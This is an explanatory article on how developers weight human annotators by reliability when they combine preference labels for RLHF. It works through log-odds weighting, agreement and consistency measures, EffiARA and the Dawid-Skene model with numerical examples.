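# Weighting annotators by reliability when combining human preference labels over time

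## How preference labels are collected and combined

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first train them to predict text and then use human judgments to adjust them so that their answers suit the people who read them. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and says which response is better. That judgment is a preference label, and training on such labels is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators differ in care, skill and taste, so they often disagree about which response is better. One remedy is to give each annotator a weight, a number that sets how much that person's labels count, and to revise the weights as new labels arrive.

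### From a prompt to a label

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with many models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the reader should check a recent source. The annotator prefers the second answer. The prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response together make one training example.

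In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that people are asked to compare responses because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The label is only relative, so a response can be preferred even when both are wrong. Annotators usually answer on a graded scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, while an eight-point scale has no middle option and forces a choice. Developers mostly reduce the grades to a winner and a loser before training.

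Many datasets have only one label per pair of responses. MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, is unusual in having four. Two come from ordinary crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject, with 227 annotators in total. To imitate typical RLHF data, *ResponseRank* (2025) picked one of the four labels at random and ignored the rest.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate procedure used at the chip maker NVIDIA. Three to five people independently judged each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team kept the three scores closest to each other, discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number. For example, if five annotators give −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3,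 the three closest scores are −2, −2 and −1. Their average is −1.67, so the final label is −2, meaning the first response is better, and the scores from the two people who preferred the second response are not used. This is a crude form of weighting, in which a score counts fully or not at all depending on how close it is to the others. The team reports very high agreement in the finished dataset (0.89 on a statistic where 1 is perfect) and credits some of it to this filtering, which would be expected to raise agreement because it removes scores that differ from the rest.

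Developers also collect labels in batches. Lambert explains that preference data work best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, so they collect labels, train, and then collect again on the new model's responses. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reports collecting over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. As the model improved, annotators called far more pairs nearly equal because both answers were now good. An annotator who joined in the last weeks therefore had a harder job than one who worked only in the first weeks. More recently, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a Meta chat model, with new comparisons used in each cycle.

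### From labels to a trained model

The standard way to use the labels is to fit a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt x and a response and returns a score r. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. With a gap of 1 the better response wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3 it wins 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training picks the scores that make the observed labels most probable, which means minimizing the loss −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all pairs. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

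Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the language model directly to the labels, without a reward model. In place of the reward model's score, it uses how much more probable a response is under the model being trained than under its starting version. The choice between a reward model and DPO affects how long a label stays in use. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data available at each round but ran DPO only on the latest batches.

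A wrong label does damage out of proportion to its share of the data. If the reward model already scores the better response 1 point above the other, it gives that response a 0.73 probability of being preferred. A correct label then widens the gap with a force of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 (the slope of the loss), while a mistaken label narrows it with a force of 0.73, almost three times as strong, because the model had given that label a low probability. The formula also has no term for who gave the label. As Liu and colleagues point out, it assumes that every annotator chooses by the same process.

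Developers can weight annotators by reliability at either of two stages. When several people have judged the same pair, developers can weight their judgments while combining them into a single consensus label. Alternatively, they can multiply each label's loss by a weight during training, so that labels from trusted annotators change the model more.

### Majority vote and weighted vote

The simplest consensus label is the majority vote, which picks the response with more votes. It works well when mistakes are scattered. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) collected ten labels per item from anonymous online workers for several language tasks. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the majority vote of ten workers matched the expert answer 89.7% of the time. Some individual workers were very accurate, others were careless,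 and a few gave answers that were mostly noise.

A weighted vote lets some annotators count more than others. Each vote is scored +1 for response A or −1 for response B, then multiplied by its annotator's weight, and A wins if the sum is positive. Equal weights give the same result as a majority vote, so any improvement over a majority vote depends on how the weights are set.

### The log-odds weight

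If the developer knows how accurate each annotator is, there is a best answer, and it follows from Bayes' rule. Let p be the probability that an annotator picks the better response. Suppose that before anyone votes, A and B are equally likely to be better, so the odds are 1 to 1. If A really is better, this annotator votes for A with probability p. If B is better, the annotator votes for A by mistake, with probability 1 − p. By Bayes' rule a vote for A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. When the annotators err independently, the factors from all the votes multiply together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

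log-odds that A is better = sum over annotators of (vote) × log(p/(1 − p)).

The best guess is A when the sum is positive and B when it is negative. This is a weighted vote, with each vote given the log-odds weight log(p/(1 − p)). Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the result to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other way of combining the votes makes fewer errors on average. If A and B are not equally likely at the outset, one adds an easily estimated constant to the sum.

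With natural logarithms, an accuracy of 0.6 gives a weight of 0.41, 0.9 gives 2.20 and 0.99 gives 4.60. Someone who guesses at random has accuracy 0.5 and weight zero. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so the person's label counts as a vote for the other option. This helps because if someone is wrong 70% of the time, the other option is right 70% of the time. Berend and Kontorovich also prove that the error rate of this vote is at most exp(−Φ/2), where Φ is the sum of (p − ½) × log(p/(1 − p)) over the annotators and p is each annotator's accuracy. A person with accuracy 0.9 adds 0.88 to Φ and a person with accuracy 0.6 adds only 0.04, so adding a few annotators who are close to chance lowers the bound very little.

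If one annotator has accuracy 0.9 and two others have accuracy 0.6 each, their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two less accurate annotators have a combined weight of 0.81, which is less than 2.20, so the most accurate annotator decides every item.

| What happens | Probability | Majority vote | Log-odds vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful annotator right, at least one other right | 75.6% | right | right |
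| Careful annotator right, both others wrong | 14.4% | wrong | right |
| Careful annotator wrong, both others right | 3.6% | right | wrong |
| Careful annotator wrong, at least one other wrong | 6.4% | wrong | wrong |

Here the log-odds vote is right 90% of the time and the majority vote 79.2%, which is worse than the careful annotator would do alone. When the two weaker annotators agree with each other but not with the careful one, they are wrong four times as often as they are right (14.4% of all comparisons against 3.6%), yet their label still wins the majority vote. At least six annotators of accuracy 0.6 would all have to agree to justify overruling the careful one.

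Even quite uneven weights can leave every label unchanged. If the other two annotators had accuracy 0.8, their weights would be 1.39 each, which together exceed the most accurate annotator's 2.20. The weighted vote would then give the same label as the majority vote on every item, and both would be right 92.8% of the time. With three annotators and positive weights, ties aside, either one annotator decides every label or the majority does.

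### The two assumptions

The derivation assumes that annotators make errors independently. Suppose that the two annotators with accuracy 0.8 always give the same answer, perhaps because both prefer the longer response. Their two votes provide no more information than one, but the formula counts both, so they outvote the careful annotator whenever they disagree with that annotator. The accuracy of the weighted vote drops from 92.8% to 80%, which is lower than the careful annotator's accuracy alone. Shared mistakes are quite likely in preference data. Lambert lists several biases that annotators tend to share, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting and flattery.

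It also needs one right answer per item, since otherwise "accuracy" has no meaning. *Towards Group Learning* (2022), which uses the same rule, considers a yes-or-no issue with one right answer. Preference labels fit this assumption less well. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, describes preferences as what developers turn to when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two poems is better. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts who judged the same MultiPref item disagreed 50.1% of the time. Some of that may be one expert calling a tie where the other saw a narrow winner, but the rate is high for people who screened as experts. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, posit a hidden "true preference" for each pair as a working assumption, but say they do not mean a single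 objectively correct answer. This is a reasonable way to get a usable label, though it leaves open whether an annotator who departs from the hidden preference has made a mistake or wants something else.

### When accuracies are unknown

Even where both assumptions hold, the developer has to estimate each annotator's accuracy. The developer can test annotators on gold items, whose answers someone has settled independently, but a short test gives unreliable weights. Eight correct answers out of ten give a weight of 1.39, nine give 2.20, and ten give an infinite weight, which would let that annotator permanently overrule everyone else. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyze a less extreme weight, the observed accuracy minus one half. Gold answers can also be wrong. In one of the tasks that Snow and colleagues ran, the workers voted 9 to 1 against the expert label and were right.

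Most preference data have no gold items, so weighting methods try to estimate reliability from the labels themselves, for instance from how often annotators agree. This requires several labels per item and a record of who gave each one, and few public datasets have both. Jha looked at four and found two unusable for comparing annotators, because no two people rate the same item in PRISM and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 came without annotator identities.

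### Entropy

Another quantity that requires no known answers is Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread. If the possible outcomes have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

in bits, where an outcome with share zero adds nothing. With two outcomes the entropy runs from 0, when one of them has everything, to 1, when they split evenly. For five votes on one pair of responses:

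- A 5-0 vote has entropy 0.
- A 4-1 vote has shares 0.8 and 0.2, and entropy 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits.
- A 3-2 vote has shares 0.6 and 0.4, and entropy 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits.

In a group of five, one dissenter raises the entropy from 0 to 0.72, most of the way to its maximum, and a second adds only 0.25. Entropy also does not depend on which response won or who voted for it, so a 4-1 vote scores 0.72 whether the dissenter is the most careful annotator in the group or the least. Its meaning depends on the distribution it is computed over. Entropy can also be computed over all the answers a single annotator has given, where a high value means something quite different from disagreement within a group.

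The entropy of the votes captures how divided the annotators were, which a consensus label loses. Huang and colleagues object that ordinary training treats a 3-2 vote like a 5-0 vote, because both are reduced to a winner and a loser. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the loss on a consensus label keeps falling however wide the gap between the two scores grows, but the loss on all five votes of a 3-2 split is lowest at a gap of 0.41, where the predicted preference is 60%.

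## What it means for an annotator to be reliable

The log-odds weight depends only on the probability that an annotator picks the better response. Developers seldom know this probability, so they measure something that should correlate with it. There are three main measures, and an annotator can do well on one and badly on another.

### Accuracy, agreement and self-consistency

Accuracy is the share of gold items on which an annotator's label matches the settled answer. Someone who gets 45 out of 50 right has an accuracy of 0.9. This is the only measure of the three that compares labels with the right answer, but it doesn't measure how reliable the annotator is on subjects that the gold items leave out.

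Agreement is the share of an annotator's labels that match other annotators' labels on the same pairs. A developer can compare the annotator with each colleague or with the consensus label, and several formulas correct for matches that happen by chance.

Self-consistency is the share of repeated items on which an annotator gives the same answer as before. To measure it, the developer can show the same pair again later, reword the prompt without changing its meaning, or swap the order of the two responses. After a swap, the annotator's answer counts as the same if they choose the same response, not the same position.

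Self-consistency puts an upper limit on accuracy. If a pair has one right answer and an annotator answers it differently on two occasions, one of those answers is wrong. An annotator who repeats a share s of their answers therefore has an accuracy of at most (1 + s)/2, which is 85% for someone who repeats 70%. High consistency does not guarantee high accuracy, since a person can give the same wrong answer every time.

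### Four imagined annotators

Suppose a project has 100 pairs of responses, each with a right answer, and shows the two responses in each pair in random order. The regular annotators are all right on 70 ordinary pairs and all wrong on the other 30, which need specialist knowledge. Four people join. One always picks the first response, one picks at random, one always picks the longer response, and one is a specialist who gets all 100 right. The longer response is the better one in 55 of the ordinary pairs but in only 5 of the specialist pairs. The table shows each newcomer's expected score, with a pass mark of 75%.

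| Newcomer | Accuracy | Agreement with the regulars | Self-consistency, repeated or reworded | Self-consistency, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first | 50%, fails | 50%, fails | 100%, passes | 0%, fails |
| Answers at random | 50%, fails | 50%, fails | 50%, fails | 50%, fails |
| Prefers longer answers | 60%, fails | 80%, passes | 100%, passes | 100%, passes |
| Specialist | 100%, passes | 70%, fails | 100%, passes | 100%, passes |

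Agreement ranks the last two people in the wrong order. The one who prefers longer answers makes the same mistakes as the regulars on 25 of the 30 specialist pairs, which raises their agreement score, while all 30 lower the specialist's score. Self-consistency can't distinguish the two. Accuracy can, but only if the gold items include specialist pairs. If the gold items come only from the ordinary pairs, the person who prefers longer answers scores 55 out of 70, or 79%, and passes.

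Of the self-consistency checks, only the reversed pairs catch a person who always picks the first response. Milder versions of this habit are common, at least among language models that choose between texts. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs of such models and found that the order of the texts decided 8% to 84% of items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%.

Careless annotators are usually careless only some of the time. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models an annotator who judges each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. If careful judgments are right 90% of the time and η is 0.8, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. This annotator would probably pass a gold test, even though one in five of their labels is random.

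### How stable people's answers are

People often change their preference labels when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the gap is expected. Even a careful annotator who chooses A three times out of four will give matching answers only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. An annotator who gets many close pairs will therefore look less reliable than a colleague who gets easier ones.

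Annotators can also be consistent with themselves but agree only modestly with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated rating fell within one point of the original, but the correlation between annotators was 0.69 for ratings of form and only 0.45 for ratings of meaning.

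Checking whether annotators are self-consistent requires asking them to judge the same responses again. Asking them to confirm or explain their earlier labels is a weak test, because people are poor at noticing when someone has changed their answer. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) showed 50 participants responses they had rejected as if they had chosen them. Each participant saw four such swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. Some justified a choice they had never made.

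### A reliability score built from consistency

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose weighting annotators by their self-consistency. They argue that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before combining them. They start from survey research in the 1960s, in which people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly random replies.

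Four things can make an annotator's answer unstable. The annotator may have no preference and answer only because the task requires it, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. They may form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, so that a different wording produces a different answer. They may have misread the task. Or they may hold a real view that hasn't settled yet.

To detect these, the authors define four kinds of consistency for each annotator a:

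- Temporal consistency, Temp_a, is the share of repeated items that the annotator answers the same way both times.
- Framing consistency, Frame_a, is the same share for items that differ only in wording.
- Order consistency, Order_a, is the same share for pairs shown in both orders.
- Cross-item consistency, Cross_a, is the correlation between the annotator's answers to different items that concern the same underlying value.

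For scores on a 100-point scale, the authors suggest counting two answers as the same if they lie within about 15 points of each other. The measures then combine into a reliability score, which multiplies the annotator's share of the training loss:

Reliability_a = g(Temp_a, Frame_a, Order_a, Cross_a)

L = sum over annotators of Reliability_a × L_a

Here L_a is the loss on annotator a's labels. The authors leave g open and suggest a weighted average, the minimum of the four, or a series of checks that starts with temporal consistency.

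The choice of g makes a large difference. Leaving cross-item consistency aside, the annotator who always picks the first response has scores of 1, 1 and 0. A plain average gives 0.67 and the minimum gives 0. The random annotator gets 0.5 either way. Averaging therefore gives the first-response annotator more weight than the random one, although neither's labels contain any information about which response is better. The random annotator also gets half the weight of a perfect one, whereas the log-odds weight would be zero. Rescaling each share so that 50% counts as zero would fix this for the random annotator, but the annotator who prefers longer answers gets full weight under every version. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this limit and call consistency necessary but not sufficient.

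They recommend that repeats make up 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and that each annotator answer at least 15 to 20 repeats. Even with 20 repeats, chance has a large effect on the score. If the pass mark is 15 out of 20, an annotator who answers at random passes only 2% of the time, but one whose true rate of self-agreement is 80% fails about 20% of the time. An annotator who judges only 100 pairs would see 5 to 8 repeats at the recommended rate, too few for a usable score.

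### What happened when inconsistent annotators were removed

The study didn't train a reward model with these weights and describes their effect on reward models as an open question. It analyzed two existing datasets, PRISM, where people score responses from 1 to 100, and PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Both analyses therefore concern scores, not choices between two responses.

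The authors found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person had scored an identical prompt and response at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The authors classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences built on the spot, 4 as task errors and 1 as an unsettled view. Because they selected only inconsistent cases, these proportions don't show how common each kind is in the data as a whole. The classification also relied on their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so they unsurprisingly classed every greeting as a non-attitude.

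PluriHarms compared similar prompts. On three pairs judged equivalent in meaning, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version of it. The two versions' average ratings also differed by 15 points, so either the wording affected many people or the two requests weren't quite equivalent.

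For the filtering experiment, the authors used a different statistic, the inconsistency ratio. It is the variance of an annotator's ratings within one theme of harm, divided by the average variance of equally sized random sets of that person's ratings. If the ratings within a theme have a variance of 300 and the random sets have an average variance of 600, the ratio is 0.5. The authors then split the annotators at the median ratio.

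This ratio uses no repeated items and is a doubtful measure of reliability. A theme can contain both mild and dangerous prompts, so an annotator who rates them 10 and 95 for good reason gets a high ratio, while one who rates everything in the theme 90 gets zero. That may help explain why the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. The authors instead describe the inconsistent annotators as systematically more permissive.

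The paper's abstract states that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. Its appendix reports a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took their majority verdict, with 50 as the cut-off for harmful. Compared with draws from everyone, the label changed on 17 prompts when the draws came only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% could be the 17 flips out of about 91 prompts, or the two counts added together, 28 out of about 150. In the second case, the figure would include flips that came from removing the more consistent annotators.

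A flipped label shows that the result depends on who votes, but not which result was better, because the simulation had no gold answers to compare with. Labels near the cut-off also flip very easily. For example, scores of 30, 45, 52, 55 and 80 make a prompt harmful by three votes to two. Replacing the 52 with a 48 makes the prompt harmless, though the average falls by less than a point. Dropping half the annotators at random would also flip some labels, and the 17 flips mean little without the number of random flips for comparison.

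### When one number per annotator is too few

Most methods that learn reliability from the labels give each annotator a single number. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated one for each of the 227 MultiPref annotators, and most were close to 1, with a tail of much lower values. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* estimates each worker's competence together with the scores of the items they compare. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses a common form of the single number, a factor θ that multiplies the gap between two responses' scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. An ideal annotator has θ = 1 and a random one has θ = 0. An annotator with θ = 0.5 picks the better response 82% of the time when the gap is 3 and 62% of the time when it is 1. This model lets an annotator's accuracy vary with the size of the gap but not with the subject matter.

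Huang and colleagues use a table of error rates for each annotator, giving the probability of each label for each possible true preference. The table can represent an annotator who favours one label whatever the truth, but it is the same for every subject.

Giving each annotator a single reliability score can waste a specialist's knowledge. Suppose a doctor is right on 95% of medical pairs and 55% of all others, and one pair in five is medical. The doctor's overall accuracy is 63%, which gives a log-odds weight of 0.53, but the right weight on medical pairs is 2.94. Three generalists with accuracy 0.7 have a combined weight of 2.54, so if they all disagree with the doctor on a medical pair, they outvote the doctor under the single weight but not under the correct one.

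Some evidence suggests that reliability does vary this way. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the variance of the inconsistency ratio was more than four times as large between themes (0.036) as between annotators (0.008). Part of the variation between themes may come from themes that mix mild and severe prompts. Age, education, politics and other personal traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that agreement among experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. Differences in taste may account for more of that gap than differences in skill.

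Reliability also depends on access to information. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people working without AI tools had an agreement rate of 81% on objective tasks, compared with 87% for language models and human curators working together. On subjective tasks, the rates were almost the same, at 76% and 77%.

The obvious remedy is to measure a separate accuracy for each annotator in each subject, but with twenty gold items in each of ten subjects, that takes 200 items per person. In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) proposed a method to avoid this much testing. They adjusted the Bradley-Terry model for how well an annotator's feedback on a given comparison was likely to match that person's true values, given what the annotator could be expected to know and judge. In a setting where they expected unreliable labels, the resulting preference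 models valued factual correctness more than models from existing methods did.

Later work makes the adjustment in different ways. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) models what the evaluator believes the AI system did, so that a developer can interpret feedback from someone who misunderstood what the system did. Xu, Ye and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry model for the choice a person intends and add a step in which outside factors reverse the label with a probability that depends on the item.

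Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that the 2024 approach lowers the weight of everyone who answers a difficult question, including those who get it right. They set the weight by the answer as well. A language model estimates the probability D that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias, such as ignoring how common a disease is when judging a diagnosis. The factor on the score gap is then

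β = σ(k(t − D)),

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply the weight falls around it. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, a label with D = 0.1 gets a weight of 0.98 and a label with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

They tested this on questions with known answers, using simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. The model gave the right answer 42.4% of the time before training, about 1.7% after training with any fixed weight, and 67.6% after training with these weights. However, a weight that depends on which answer the annotator chose lets the language model's judgment override the annotator's, and the results depended heavily on how accurate that judgment was. For the 21 biases that the language model recognized more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 points higher than with fixed weights. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most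 one point.

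## Weights from agreement between annotators

Agreement is the easiest kind of reliability to compute because it requires neither gold items nor repeated ones. Some developers also use it to choose annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team filtered workers by agreement in 2022, while an Anthropic team that year did not and chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues.

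### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement flatters annotators, since two people who both guess at random still match half the time. Chance-corrected scores subtract the matches that guessing would produce:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both equal 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each of the two annotators uses each label, while alpha estimates it from all annotators' labels pooled.

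Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs. They both choose A on 50 pairs and both choose B on 20, so they agree on 70%. One chose A 60 times in total and the other 70. If they had labelled at random at those rates, they would both have chosen A on 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs and both chosen B on 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, so chance agreement is 54%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54) = 0.35. For alpha, the pooled share of A is 65%, so chance agreement is 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% and alpha is 0.34. Alpha can also handle missing labels and more than two annotators, which suits preference data, where each annotator sees only some of the pairs.

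Both scores depend on the mix of items as well as on the annotators. Two annotators who are each right 90% of the time, and who err independently, agree on 82% of pairs. If A is the better response in half the pairs, their kappa is 0.64. If A is better in 95% of them, chance agreement rises to 76% and kappa falls to 0.25, although both annotators are as accurate as before. With two-way labels, developers can avoid this by randomizing which response they call A.

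Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, note that two people who make the same mistake still count as agreeing, and that two people who are always wrong on a two-way choice agree perfectly. They also warn that researchers rarely report how uncertain agreement scores are. Even when the correct answers are known, someone who gets 80 out of 100 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 72% to 88%, and agreement scores are less certain than that.

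### Average agreement with the other annotators

To score one annotator, a developer can average that person's agreement with each colleague. Under the assumptions behind the log-odds weight (one right answer per pair, independent errors, and A and B equally likely to be better), this average has a simple link to accuracy. Two annotators with accuracies p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Chance agreement is one half, and the corrected score simplifies to

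kappa = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Each factor is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for one who guesses.

If three annotators, Ana, Ben and Cleo, have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, their factors are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Kappa is then 0.48 for Ana and Ben, 0.16 for Ana and Cleo, and 0.12 for Ben and Cleo. The averages are 0.32 for Ana, 0.30 for Ben and 0.14 for Cleo, which ranks them correctly. However, each average also depends on the annotator's colleagues. If Ana worked with two people of accuracy 0.6, her average would be 0.16, barely above Cleo's 0.14, although her own work would be just as good. Plain averages can therefore be unfair in a large project, where annotators see different pairs and so have different colleagues.

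### EffiARA: agreement with reliable people counts for more

An obvious correction is to give more credit for agreeing with reliable colleagues. Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection*, did this in a framework called EffiARA. Annotator i's reliability is

R_i = λ × (agreement with own earlier labels) + (1 − λ) × (average over colleagues j of R_j × a_ij),

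where a_ij is the agreement between i and j, usually measured by alpha, and λ sets how much self-consistency counts. The definition is circular, because each score depends on the others, so the calculation proceeds in rounds. Everyone starts at 1. After each round the developer divides all the scores by their mean, so that they average 1 again, and repeats until they stop changing.

The table applies this to Ana, Ben and Cleo with λ = 0, so only agreement with colleagues counts. (EffiARA calls for at least five annotators, each sharing items with four others.) In the second round, for example, Ana's average is (1.18 × 0.48 + 0.55 × 0.16)/2 = 0.33.

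| | Ana (accuracy 0.9) | Ben (0.8) | Cleo (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Round 1, average | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Round 1, score | 1.26 | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| Round 2, average | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Round 2, score | 1.18 | 1.21 | 0.62 |
| Score after many rounds | 1.21 | 1.18 | 0.61 |
| Log-odds weight, rescaled to average 1 | 1.65 | 1.04 | 0.30 |

Ben overtakes Ana in the second round because each one's score depends on the other's previous score, and Ana's was the highest. The scores swing back and forth before settling in the right order, so a developer who stopped after two rounds would rank the two best annotators wrongly. A positive λ would damp the swings because an annotator's agreement with their own earlier labels stays fixed from round to round.

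The final scores are also much closer together than the log-odds weights. Ben and Cleo together have 1.79 against Ana's 1.21, so they outvote her whenever they both disagree with her. The weighted vote is therefore the same as a majority vote, which is right 87.6% of the time. With log-odds weights, Ana decides every pair, and the vote is right 90% of the time. Cook and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, which is that their formula doesn't sufficiently reward people for disagreeing with bad annotators or punish them for disagreeing with good ones. For example, Ana's score rises a little when she agrees with Cleo and never rises when they disagree.

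### How much the EffiARA weights changed

Cook and colleagues tested the method on roughly 2,100 posts about the war in Ukraine. Six computer science students judged whether each post repeated a known false claim. Most posts had one annotator and some had two. After a two-week break, the students relabelled 120 posts each. The researchers then trained two small language models to classify posts. They used the reliability scores to average the labels on posts with two annotators and to weight each post in the loss.

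TwHIN-BERT's best macro-F1 score with weights (an average of accuracy-like scores for each class, where 1 is perfect) was 0.740, compared with 0.691 for the same kind of training without weights. For Llama-3.2-1B, the scores were 0.756 and 0.730. The reported significance tests instead compared the best weighted result with unweighted training on single-class labels, which discard the annotators' uncertainty. The difference was significant for TwHIN-BERT (p = 0.008) but not for Llama (p = 0.675). When the models trained on single-class labels, the same combined weights lowered TwHIN-BERT's score from 0.699 to 0.677 and Llama's from 0.738 to 0.726.

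The weights are unlikely to have had a large effect because they were nearly equal, with combined scores from 0.96 to 1.04. The range was narrow partly because averaging agreement and self-consistency cancelled most of the difference between students. The student who agreed most with the others (1.12) was the least self-consistent (0.82), and the student who agreed least (0.89) was the most self-consistent (1.16). The student who agreed least could have been careless and repeated the same mistakes, or careful and read the task differently.

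Developers can also use the scores to decide which annotators to replace. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) describes a project on Chinese news where replacing one low-scoring annotator with a high-scoring one raised average alpha from 0.396 to 0.465. Removing the person who agrees least with the others will nearly always raise average agreement, even if that person was right.

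When preferences are expected to differ, some researchers don't use agreement between people to set weights. Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *RobotEQ 3.0*, asked ten people which actions they would prefer a robot to take in 1,800 scenes. When averaging results across people, they weighted each person by how often their choices stayed the same on 20 repeated scenes, so that unusual tastes would not lower anyone's weight.

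### The Dawid-Skene model

A more principled approach is to write down how true preferences and annotators' errors would produce the observed labels, and then find the error rates that fit best. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, did this for patient records, where several doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Applied to preference labels, the model has three parts:

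- Each pair has a hidden true preference t. The share of pairs with true preference t is π_t.
- Each annotator j has an error table. The entry C_j(t, k) is the probability that j gives label k when the true preference is t, so each row adds up to 1.
- Once the true preference is fixed, annotators choose their labels independently.

The probability of all the labels on one pair is then

P(labels) = sum over t of π_t × (product over annotators j of C_j(t, label from j)).

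Multiplying this over all pairs gives the likelihood, and the best-fitting shares and tables maximize it. They are hard to find directly because the true preferences are unknown, so expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between two easier steps. The E-step holds the tables fixed and computes the probability of each true preference for each pair. The M-step holds those probabilities fixed and recomputes the tables and shares.

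Passonneau and Carpenter give an example of the E-step that carries over directly to preferences. Suppose A is the better response in 20% of pairs and B in 80%. Dan and Eve vote for A, and Fay votes for B. Their current error tables give these probabilities:

| Annotator | Label | Probability of that label if A is better | Probability if B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | A | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Eve | A | 0.65 | 0.30 |
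| Fay | B | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Multiplying down the columns, with the shares included, gives

- A better: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- B better: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that A is better is 0.00975/(0.00975 + 0.0768) = 0.11, although two of the three annotators chose A. The unequal shares explain only part of this. With equal shares, the probability would still be only 0.34, because Fay's vote favours B by 8 to 1, while Dan's and Eve's together favour A by about 4 to 1.

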